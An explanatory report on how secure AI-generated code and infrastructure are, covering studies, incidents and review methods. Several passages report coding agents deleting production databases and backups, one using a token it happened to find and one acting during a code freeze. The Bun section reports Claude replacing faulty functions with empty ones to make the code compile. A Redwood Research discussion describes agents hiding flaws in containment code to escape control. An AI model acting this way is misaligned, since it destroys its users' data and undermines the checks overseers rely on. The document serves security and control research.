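Laboratory tests leave out the people and tools that catch mistakes before release. To study code that developers had published, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments that credited an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". They collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript and were able to analyze 7,117. CodeQL found at least one potential vulnerability in 12.1% of the analyzed files. The rate was at least 16% in Python for every AI tool with Python results, but about 9% or lower in JavaScript and TypeScript.

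This rate is lower than in the tests built around common mistakes, but it has no human baseline either. More than nine in ten of the files credited ChatGPT, in a version that is now very old. People who credit an AI tool in a comment may also be less experienced than most programmers. Humans may have written some of the flawed code, because the researchers counted everything after the comment as AI-generated, and the first security flaw typically appeared 43 lines later. The files are public on GitHub, but they may never have run on a server that anyone uses.

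*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from five coding agents and from people. Taken together, the agents' changes did not have significantly more of any type of vulnerability than people's. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of the agents' changes and 2.2% of people's, but the rate varied by agent and was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for Codex. The study did not give people and agents the same tasks, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

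*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that changes by AI preceded human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. This could mean that AI introduces fewer bugs, but the authors think developers mainly gave the agents bug fixing and maintenance, which is consistent with the idea that agents often get safer work. The census also found that relying on a single detection method can undercount Claude Code's changes by a factor of up to 30. Code that researchers label as human therefore probably includes some AI-generated code, which makes any difference between the two look smaller than it is.

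Some vulnerabilities from AI tools have reached published software. *Vibe Security Radar*, a project at Georgia Tech's SSLab, looks for them among CVEs, the entries in a public list of specific vulnerabilities in released software. By March 24, 2026, it had scanned 46,831 security advisories from the previous 11 months and traced 78 CVEs to AI-generated code. It rated 43 of the 78 as critical or high severity. One of the 78 was a path traversal flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent program, that let an attacker write files outside a temporary folder. The project attributed the flaw to Claude Code.

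Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count of vulnerabilities traced to AI-generated code rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Rising use of AI could explain this growth even if the code was getting safer. The count also misses many cases. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher because developers often remove the traces of AI. OpenClaw alone had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but the researchers could confirm AI's role in only about 20.

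If Zhao is right, AI-generated code accounted for about 390 to 780 of the vulnerabilities, or 1% to 2% of the advisories. This small share doesn't show that AI-generated code is safe, because many advisories concern software that people wrote before AI tools were common, and nobody knows how much of the rest AI wrote. Zhao also warns against treating the count as a ratio, because AI may have written the code even in cases that show no clear signs of it.

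None of these studies examined code inside an AI company, where newer models write most of the code and security staff may check it. The evidence from public projects gives no clear sign that AI-written changes are less secure than human-written ones, but the more controlled comparison suggests that AI-written code is less secure in some languages. Neither accounts for how much more code a company produces when it uses AI.

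### How safer code can still mean more flaws

The number of vulnerabilities a company creates is the number per line multiplied by the number of lines. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines a month without AI, and they contain five vulnerabilities. With AI, the engineer produces eight times as much code, the increase Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. If the AI-generated code has half as many vulnerabilities per line, or 2.5 per 1,000 lines, the engineer's 8,000 lines contain 20 vulnerabilities, four times as many as before.

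| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 1,000 lines | 8,000 lines | 45,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (half the human rate) | 2.5 | 20 | 113 |
| 5 (the human rate) | 5 | 40 | 225 |
| 15 (three times the human rate) | 15 | 120 | 675 |

The last column uses the 45-fold increase that Anthropic reported for the third quarter. To keep the total at five, the rate would have to fall by almost 88% if there were eight times as much code, and by almost 98% if there were 45 times as much. The studies above contain no evidence that AI-generated code is that much safer than human code.

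This calculation overstates the danger if much of the extra code is in experiments or scripts that no attacker can reach, or if it replaces older code that was worse. It understates the danger if agents copy flaws from the surrounding code, because each new vulnerability can then raise the rate of vulnerabilities in later code. More code may also bring more useful features, so a company could accept more flaws in total and still have fewer per feature.

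Checks can make up the difference if they catch a larger share of the vulnerabilities. If the company used to catch 80% of the engineer's five vulnerabilities a month, one got through. With 20 a month, it must catch 95% to let only one through, while checking eight times as much code.

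## How AI-generated code fails in infrastructure

A flaw in infrastructure code usually does more harm than one in an ordinary application, a difference that is lost when vulnerabilities are simply counted. Infrastructure code consists of the configuration files that define servers, networks, storage and access rights. It determines who can access what, and therefore how much harm other flaws can do.

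One file can also configure thousands of machines. If 40 services share a template and each runs on 20 machines in each of three regions, a mistake in the template reaches 2,400 machines. *AI's Hidden Security Debt* (2025), a post by the cloud security vendor Palo Alto Networks, warns that automated pipelines may deploy such files several times a day. Once somebody notices the mistake, correcting the template corrects all 2,400 machines.

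Nobody has a firm figure for how many cloud security incidents start with faulty infrastructure code or configuration. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026) cites an estimate of 68% for faulty infrastructure code. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly 23% for incorrectly configured resources.

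### AI and human infrastructure code compared

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compares AI-generated infrastructure code with human-written code. Shaw gave 100 system descriptions to 12 model setups, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, then ran three scanners on the 1,196 resulting files and on 634 human-written templates. Among files of similar size, the AI-generated files had about 3.5 times as many warnings per resource (a server, storage bucket or similar item). The ratio was 4.9 for files with a single resource, the short kind that reviewers are least likely to read closely, but only 1.4 for the largest files, where the difference could be due to chance.

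The true gap between AI and human files may be smaller. In 52 of the 100 descriptions, Shaw asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so a model that complied was following instructions. Without those tasks, every AI setup still did 2.4 to 3.9 times worse than people. The human files came from public collections that included reference designs, which are probably more careful than everyday work. Shaw's counting tool also missed resources in some types of AI file. This made those files look smaller and worse than they were, which may explain part of the gap in the shortest ones.

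Models seldom add security protections unless asked. Vargas and colleagues had seven models write code for Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from configuration files. When the instructions didn't mention security, Claude Opus 4's code passed the Trivy security scanner only four times. When the instructions listed the exact rules, it passed in 124 of 134 attempts. GPT-5.4 did best with general advice and worse with the detailed list, which led it to attempt more complicated designs. Almost nothing passed a stricter scanner, Checkov, but its most common findings were missing event notifications and missing copies in a second region, neither of which lets an attacker in.

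LLMs can write insecure infrastructure code even when asked for secure code. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on 89 tasks based on insecure scripts from GitHub. ChatGPT's answers had security problems and no warning in 75% of cases, and Gemini's in 56%. The rates fell to 44% and 34% when the prompts explicitly asked for secure code.

### Access roles broader than the task

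Palo Alto Networks describes asking an AI assistant for a role, or set of permissions, that lets one small program read and write files in Amazon's storage service. The assistant may return a role that covers every storage bucket in the account. The program still works, and ordinary tests won't reveal the problem because an unnecessary permission doesn't cause an error. At an AI company, a log-processing job with such a role could read model weights stored in the same account.

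People also often give roles broader permissions than they need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of real cloud applications, reports that developers use wildcards, symbols that stand for "everything", to deploy faster. A role can also become too broad without anyone changing it, when the cloud provider splits one permission into several narrower ones. AI mainly makes the problem more frequent, because it writes many more roles. It could also help, because an agent can be asked to compile an exact list of permissions, a task people find tedious.

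### Databases left open: Moltbook

In January 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all its code. Security researchers browsing the site like normal users found within minutes that anyone could read and change its entire production database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service that web pages can query directly. Each page contains a key that any visitor can see, which is safe by design because the key only identifies the project. Row-level security rules protect the data by setting which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the public key could read or change every record. The exposed data included 1.5 million tokens for controlling agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which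 contained OpenAI keys.

Moltbook needed several attempts to fix the problem. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC on January 31, and Moltbook secured three tables at 23:29. Private messages stayed exposed until 00:13. At 00:31 Wiz found that it could still edit any post, which would have let an attacker plant instructions for the thousands of agents reading the site. More exposed tables then turned up, and Moltbook secured the last of them at 01:00.

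Experienced companies also leave data public by accident, as Anthropic did with its unpublished files that March. AI lets more people make this mistake, because they can now launch a popular service without knowing that row-level security exists. The flaw is easy for both researchers and attackers to find, and a second researcher found it independently.

### Secrets in configuration files

An agent that needs a database password to get a program running may write it into the configuration file, and the password then spreads whenever someone copies the file as a template. Wiz reports that applications written entirely by AI often put keys in the code that visitors' browsers download.

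People may do this even more often, judging by the comparison of pull requests described earlier. Secrets are among the easier flaws to catch automatically, because many keys have a recognizable format.

### A configuration that works but is insecure

The next example is for Kubernetes, which runs programs in packages called containers across a group of machines called a cluster. The example runs the download service from the first section, which here keeps customers' files in a database. Palo Alto Networks describes how someone asks for a web application with database access and gets a working file that contains a password and no network rules. The example has both of these flaws and two other common mistakes, an administrator role and a privileged container.

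```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRoleBinding
metadata:
  name: downloads-access
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: ClusterRole
  name: cluster-admin
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: default
  namespace: web
---
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: downloads
  namespace: web
spec:
  replicas: 3
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: downloads}
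  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: downloads}
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: downloads
        image: registry.example.com/downloads:latest
        ports:
        - containerPort: 8080
        env:
        - name: DB_PASSWORD
          value: "example-password"
        securityContext:
          privileged: true
```

The first block assigns a role to an account. The second starts three copies of the service and has them listen on port 8080. Customers can download their files, and every ordinary test passes. These are the lines that cause trouble, along with two that are missing:

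| Line | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| `name: cluster-admin` | Gives full control of the cluster to a service that only needs to read a database |
| `name: default` | Gives the same control to every other program in the `web` group that has no account of its own |
| `downloads:latest` | Runs whichever version has the label "latest", so anyone who can publish a version can replace the one that reviewers approved |
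| `value: "example-password"` | Shows the password to everyone who can read the file |
| `privileged: true` | Removes most barriers between the container and its machine, so an attacker who takes over one can take over the other |
| No resource limits | Lets one container use up the machine's memory and processing power |
| No network policy | Lets the service connect to anything in the cluster or on the internet, and lets any program in the cluster connect to it |

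Suppose the service still has its path traversal flaw. Kubernetes puts the account's access token in a file inside the container, so an attacker can use the flaw to read the token. If the cluster accepts commands from the internet, the attacker can then use the token to control everything the cluster runs, instead of only reading a few files.

The corrected version has no administrator role:

```yaml
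apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: downloads
  namespace: web
spec:
  replicas: 3
  selector:
    matchLabels: {app: downloads}
  template:
    metadata:
      labels: {app: downloads}
    spec:
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      containers:
      - name: downloads
        image: registry.example.com/downloads@sha256:DIGEST
        ports:
        - containerPort: 8080
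        env:
        - name: DB_PASSWORD
          valueFrom:
            secretKeyRef: {name: downloads-db, key: password}
        resources:
          limits: {cpu: "1", memory: 512Mi}
        securityContext:
          runAsNonRoot: true
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
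metadata:
  name: downloads
  namespace: web
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: downloads}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - port: 8080
  egress:
  - to:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: database}
    ports:
    - port: 5432
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
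      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {port: 53, protocol: UDP}
    - {port: 53, protocol: TCP}
```

The container no longer receives a Kubernetes token. `DIGEST` stands for the fingerprint of the approved image, so nobody can substitute another. The password comes from a separate store, and the container runs as an ordinary user that can't change its own program files. The network policy allows incoming connections only from the company's gateway and outgoing connections only to the service's database and DNS.

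After installing this file, someone must also delete the old administrator role, because Kubernetes normally leaves in place anything missing from a new file. Someone must also change the password, because the old one remains in the repository's history. The network policy may have no effect, because some clusters accept such policies without enforcing them. The running program needs the new password, so the path traversal flaw could still reveal it. The database account should therefore be able to read only customers' uploads.

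### Invented package names

Build systems download outside packages by name from public registries, and models sometimes write plausible names for packages that don't exist. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, explains that models often repeat the same invented name, so an attacker can register it and publish malware under it. This is called "slopsquatting".

A 2025 USENIX Security paper by Spracklen and colleagues measured how often AI models refer to packages that do not exist when writing code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the test with five frontier models, which wrote 199,840 Python and JavaScript code samples. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common.

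Most of these mistakes do no harm. When nobody has registered the invented package name, the installation fails, and a coding agent can see the error and correct it. The danger comes when someone has registered the name and the installation succeeds. Within six months, someone had registered about 1% of the invented names. If a company's agents wrote 100,000 pieces of code a month, then at the study's rates 2,200 to 3,400 of them would contain an invented name, and perhaps 22 to 34 would install a package, which might or might not be malicious.

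The researchers had accidentally left their list of invented names online for those six months, but the published names were registered no more often than the unpublished ones, so attackers don't seem to have used the list. The threat is still real, since at least 23 packages that the models suggested had previously contained malware, and after the test someone registered a package containing malware under one of the invented names.

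Attackers have long registered common misspellings of package names to exploit typing mistakes. AI makes the errors more predictable, because an attacker can give the same models the same prompts and see which made-up names appear in the output. A company can block most of the packages attackers register this way by allowing only packages it has approved.

### Changes that break a rule elsewhere

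Some changes are correct in every file they touch but break a rule that the rest of the system depends on. Suppose a company's gateway checks every customer's login, and the services behind it trust any request they receive. An agent gives one of those services its own public address so that a partner can use it. The service's code and the new address both work as intended, but anyone on the internet can now get customer data without logging in.

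Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports a similar case from CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review tools. According to David Loker, its vice president of AI, an assistant wrote code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review but would have crashed the production database. Loker thinks large, old codebases are especially risky because little of their design is written down.

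Agents can also go wrong by relying on outdated written guidance. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Amazon replied that AI-written code caused none of them and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Nolan notes that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before the company met to discuss it.

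New employees also break unwritten rules, but they learn them over time and can ask a colleague. An agent may start each task knowing only what it finds in the files. Violations of unwritten rules are also the hardest flaws in this section to detect, because a reviewer sees the changed lines and the broken rule is not in them.

### Login checks without permission checks

A login check identifies who is making a request, and a permission check determines whether that person is allowed to make it. Code with only a login check looks protected because it blocks anyone who isn't logged in, but a logged-in customer can read another customer's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. The requirement that customers see only their own invoices is the kind of unstated rule that agents usually missed in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

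In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, used a valid login to delete the company's production database and its backups. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a Railway token on the user's machine. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one covered the customer's whole account, and the token creation process did not make the difference obvious. Railway's system confirmed that the token was valid and deleted the data immediately. A person who deleted the same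 data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

Railway recovered all the data from copies that PocketOS couldn't see. On May 1, it announced that deletions by programs would also be reversible for 48 hours (Railway, 2026). The weakness didn't come from AI-generated code, since Railway's system had always worked this way and ordinary scripts had relied on it. AI made it more dangerous, because few people who come across a powerful token while fixing something else would try it on a production database.

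### Agents that delete data or cause outages

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post on alexeyondata, gives an unusually complete account of how Alexey Grigorev in February 2026 lost the database of the data-course platform he runs. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, which keeps a "state file" listing everything it has built. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating everything again.

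Grigorev noticed and stopped it, then asked the agent to remove the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied the old state file over. The agent loaded that file and chose Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything the state file lists, as the cleanest solution. The file now listed the live course platform, so the command removed the database, 2.5 years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored the data 24 hours later.

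The agent had recommended keeping the two websites' infrastructure separate, but Grigorev overruled it to save $5 to $10 a month. He blames himself for letting it run the commands. In a later Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

The cause of a 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025 is disputed. According to WIXX, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool. It said the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions.

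Both accounts can be true, since the role allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of *Financial Times* text, adds that Amazon's agents had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody had required the usual second approval. The Decoder reports that a senior employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second incident affected its cloud business, but it now requires a colleague's review for production access.

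In an earlier case reported by Fortune (2025), an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a "code freeze" meant to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by another security vendor, Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Nobody knows how many tasks agents or people completed, so this count doesn't show that agents delete data more often than people. Deletions are also easy to notice, so they probably make up a larger share of known failures than of all failures.

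Engineers have always occasionally deleted the wrong database. Abdelwahab argues that agents are different because they work faster and often fail to grasp that "production" means a running business. People who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while an agent may carry on and make it worse. The argument is convenient for a company that had just been blamed for a deletion, but it also fits Grigorev's case. It matters for frontier companies too, such as Anthropic, which routinely gives Claude that much power over internal services.

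### How much new infrastructure faster research would need

All these failures become more serious if agents write the infrastructure meant to contain those agents. In 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, asked how much of this infrastructure AI companies will need agents to write if AI greatly speeds up research.

In the optimistic case, AI agents work like today's researchers, submitting jobs to a scheduler while existing infrastructure limits what each job can access. In the pessimistic case, agents rewrite the scheduler, the operating system and the network equipment's software. Agents trying to escape control could then hide flaws in the code that enforces the limits. Shlegeris considers even the optimistic case dangerous, because agents could still corrupt training data or run unauthorized copies of a model.

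AI companies may build new infrastructure for several reasons. They may buy many kinds of chips in a hurry, and each kind may need new code. They may rebuild data centers quickly to improve physical security, or replace third-party software because they fear attackers know its flaws. Agents might also make existing code run much faster, though Shlegeris guesses that most of the speedup would come from code that doesn't affect security.

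Companies might also abandon existing protections. Today they often waste some computing power to save researchers' time, for example by giving each person a separate environment. If labor becomes cheap and computing power remains scarce, it may make sense to put many agents on one machine. That would make it much harder to keep the agents apart or track what information passes between them.

A critic of the argument replied that isolation often saves computing power, because one worker's mistake doesn't ruin other workers' jobs. This benefit grows with the number of workers, and cheap AI labor will probably be unreliable. Agents can also handle detailed permission settings that people find too tedious, which would make the agents' activity easier to monitor.

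Shlegeris agreed that finer settings would probably help, but thought agents could avoid most accidents just by following conventions, such as rules about who may change which files. Conventions would give companies the efficiency but not the security, since agents can choose to ignore them. The critic doubted that agents would be careful enough, guessing that conventions would work only if agents broke them no more than about once in a million times. A separate review step might achieve that, but it would use considerable computing power.

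The critic's weak guess was that security would improve overall, as long as the agents writing the new infrastructure did not sabotage it. Shlegeris remained unsure, and the infrastructure engineers he had consulted mostly hadn't considered how their systems would need to change.

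## Whether review and automated checks can keep up with AI-generated code

Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher, who built the core of the AI agent OpenClaw, warn that AI is producing huge amounts of bad and possibly dangerous code. In *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, Mims (2026) quotes Zechner as saying that software is already "very, very buggy compared to before" and that the problems will eventually affect everyone. Both engineers use AI for routine work but object to companies that let it replace designing and testing a system.

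Employees of the AI companies reply that AI can check AI-generated code without a person reviewing every line. Rohan Varma, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, told Mims that engineers can use Codex to probe the code it writes for security problems. He added that human engineers remain responsible for reviewing AI-generated code in critical infrastructure. Catherine Wu of Anthropic likewise said that the human "still has the end responsibility".

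Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, make a broader case for AI checking. They argue that a language model can anticipate how people will use a program and how attackers will abuse it, and can often foresee problems faster and more cheaply than people alone. Aitel joined OpenAI in 2024, but he and Geer acknowledged that nobody knew whether AI-generated code had more bugs or fewer. They also predicted that people would keep deciding which flaws attackers could really exploit, because this was "firmly beyond current AI capabilities". A year later, however, Claude turned a flaw in OpenAI's forum software into a working attack overnight.

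### Two rewrites and the checks they received

Bun is a free program that runs JavaScript code, and Claude Code is built on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. The following May, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that this took one engineer and up to 64 copies of Claude 11 days. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

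The translation added just over a million lines. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, which is an invented figure, reading it all would take about 2,500 hours. Keeping pace with Claude over those 11 days would have taken about 29 people reading eight hours a day.

Sumner mostly relied on other checks. At least two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the changed lines, not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The finished program also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, read a lot of the new code beside the old, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two.

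When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when asked to make everything compile, Claude replaced faulty functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

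The team found and fixed 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one), or about one for every 53,000 lines added. That count includes only the regressions somebody noticed, and it isn't a count of vulnerabilities. Claude carried out 11 rounds of security review after the merge, but Sumner doesn't say how many vulnerabilities it found. Claude Code has used the new version since June, so any remaining vulnerabilities could affect Anthropic's customers.

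GitHub moved more slowly when it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size, about 800,000 lines of Rust, was not affordable before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. At 400 lines an hour, three or four people reading full time could have kept up. But the pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, far more than most people can read attentively in one sitting.

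*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord among the other companies rewriting large parts of their software. But translations are the easiest large projects to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do. A new feature has no such reference, and the agent that writes it often writes its tests too. If the agent has misunderstood which customers may see a file, its tests will probably contain the same mistake.

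### What FrontierCode measures

FrontierCode is a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that tests whether a model's changes are good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, when the new version came out in October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November.

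The model's 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would accept. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets. The share of changes that meet every essential criterion must therefore be at least 49.1%. If those changes scored 80% on average, the share would be about 61%.

The FrontierCode score is weak evidence of how often AI-generated code is insecure. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how the previous version graded changes on correct behavior, whether they broke anything, clean builds and style, and the project's conventions. A change could therefore lose marks for a harmless break with a naming convention, or meet every criterion and still contain a vulnerability that none of them covers. Version 2.0 adds security patches, but its overall score combines them with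 other kinds of work.

Some of the new criteria do matter for security. In one kind of task, the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program but don't mention that a similar part has the same bug. If an agent fixes only the first part, attackers can still exploit the second while the company believes the bug is fixed. The low scores also mean that even the best models' changes often need correction on difficult tasks, which takes reviewers' time.

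### Human reviewers

A person who knows the system can notice problems that no tool has a rule for, such as a service that should never have had a public address. People are worse at checking details in long changes, and there is little good evidence on how many flaws they catch in AI-generated code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Klemmer and colleagues suggesting that developers may overestimate their ability to spot security problems.

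The blog post *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, by an engineer who has also trained models, argues that reviewers learn which colleagues get the details right and then read their work less closely. This shortcut fails with a model because its code looks right overall whether or not the details are correct, and it doesn't reliably remember corrections from one session to the next. The post's example is an AI-written messaging program that the internet company Cloudflare presented on its main blog. According to this secondhand account, the program lacked a basic check on who had sent incoming messages, and apparently nobody noticed before publication.

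Human review may also get worse over time. The same post cites research by Anthropic in which using AI impaired people's ability to read and debug code. If junior engineers learn less because agents do their work, companies will have fewer people who can review that work later. Agents also add to reviewers' workload. Zechner had to ban a programmer from a project because his or her agent kept filing false bug reports without the programmer's knowledge.

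### Scanners and random inputs

Static analysis can keep up with the volume of code, because a scanner can check every change within minutes. It works best on flaws with a recognizable pattern, and it can't detect a missing permission check unless someone has specified who should have permission. It can do badly even on clearly defined flaws. In a test by Blain and Noiseux, six common tools together caught two of 90.

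AI can reduce scanners' other problem, false alarms. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) describes earlier work by Agrawal and Ahi in which a language model read each warning alongside the surrounding code and eliminated 91% of the false ones. For the scanner in the earlier example, whose warnings were right only about a quarter of the time, the same reduction would raise that share to almost 80%, provided that the model didn't also dismiss real flaws.

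Fuzzing finds flaws by running a program on huge numbers of random inputs. A good fuzzer keeps any input that reaches code earlier inputs missed, then varies it to reach more. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes and memory errors, including ones that no reviewer would think to look for. It would probably miss the path traversal flaw in the download service, because a program that returns the wrong file doesn't crash.

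Since the rewrite, Bun's team has continuously run a fuzzer on the code that reads JavaScript, CSS and other file formats. Sumner reports 100 billion runs, which led to about 15 fixes. The fuzzer sends each bug to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix for a person to review. People can easily review 15 fixes, so this process works at almost any volume of code. But fuzzing doesn't find every bug. The team had also continuously fuzzed other parts of the old version, and still had to fix several memory errors in that version's last release.

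### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a change and explains what might be wrong with it. It doesn't need a rule for each type of flaw, as a scanner does, and it can read every change, which human reviewers can't. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that more than 12,000 organizations already have Copilot review every pull request, but these figures don't measure how many flaws the reviews catch.

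Bun's reviewers caught some subtle mistakes. In one case, the new code told an outside library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later, but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and tried to free it again. Attackers can sometimes exploit such errors to take over a program. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer found the error by reading only the changed lines.

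The same reviewers missed other mistakes. In Zig, the code inside an `assert` check always runs. Rust has a similar-looking check, `debug_assert!`, but the compiler leaves it out of the version that users receive. Claude translated an `assert` containing a necessary step into a `debug_assert!`, so the program worked in the developers' version but failed in some users' projects. Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks identical in the two languages but behaves differently, so the resemblance probably misled both the writer and the reviewers.

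Surikov measured how much AI review improves security. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 tasks prone to common vulnerabilities. A separate AI reviewer listed the problems in each program, and the original model tried to fix them. In a second version, the model also received warnings from two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit. The table gives the average number of scanner warnings per program.

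| Model | First draft | After AI review | After AI review and scanner warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

AI review alone removed 9% to 54% of the scanners' warnings, and giving the AI the scanners' results raised this to 29% to 69%. The second range overstates the improvement, because the same scanners were used to measure it. Neither range covers flaws that the scanners can't detect. Opus 4.8 wrote the safest first drafts, but its code improved least, partly because there was less to fix. If the flaws that remain in a good first draft are the ones AI reviewers find hardest to detect, AI review may also help frontier companies less, because their models are newer still.

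Between 15% and 22% of the fixes also added at least one type of warning that the first draft did not have. After the fuller treatment, a quarter to a third of the programs still had a warning. Companies therefore need to check the fixes as thoroughly as the original code.

### Security prompts and further training

Preventing a flaw takes less work than finding it later, and the easiest way to prevent one is to ask the model for secure code. Surikov describes an experiment by Bruni and colleagues in which telling the model to act as a security-conscious programmer reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56%. Having it repeatedly criticize and improve its own code reduced them by almost 69%. Kharma and colleagues reached 94.5%, but their prompt included advice on the specific weakness each task was likely to produce, and a company can give such advice only for mistakes it anticipates.

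Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in this case on examples of secure code. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared it with three kinds of prompt. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 10 unfinished programs in each of four languages. Fine-tuning removed the most weaknesses but cost more than prompting. All the methods could eliminate SQL injection, but they were less effective at checking users' input properly and limiting how many requests a user may send, because the right check or limit depends on what the program is for. As in Surikov's experiment, some fixes created new weaknesses, often in the code the models had added to check input.

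Frontier companies are unusually well placed to use fine-tuning because they train their own models. They could turn each vulnerability they find into training examples, so that one correction improves all later code. But a model could learn to pass the checks of the scanner that selected the examples without writing more secure code. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues graded their models' code with CodeQL, so their study can't rule this out.

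### Memory-safe languages

A company can also choose a language that makes certain flaws impossible to write. In C or Zig, a program can release a piece of memory and then keep using it. If an attacker's data ends up there, the program may use it as if it were the program's own data. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use memory after releasing it. The compiler applies the same rules to all code, however quickly an agent writes it.

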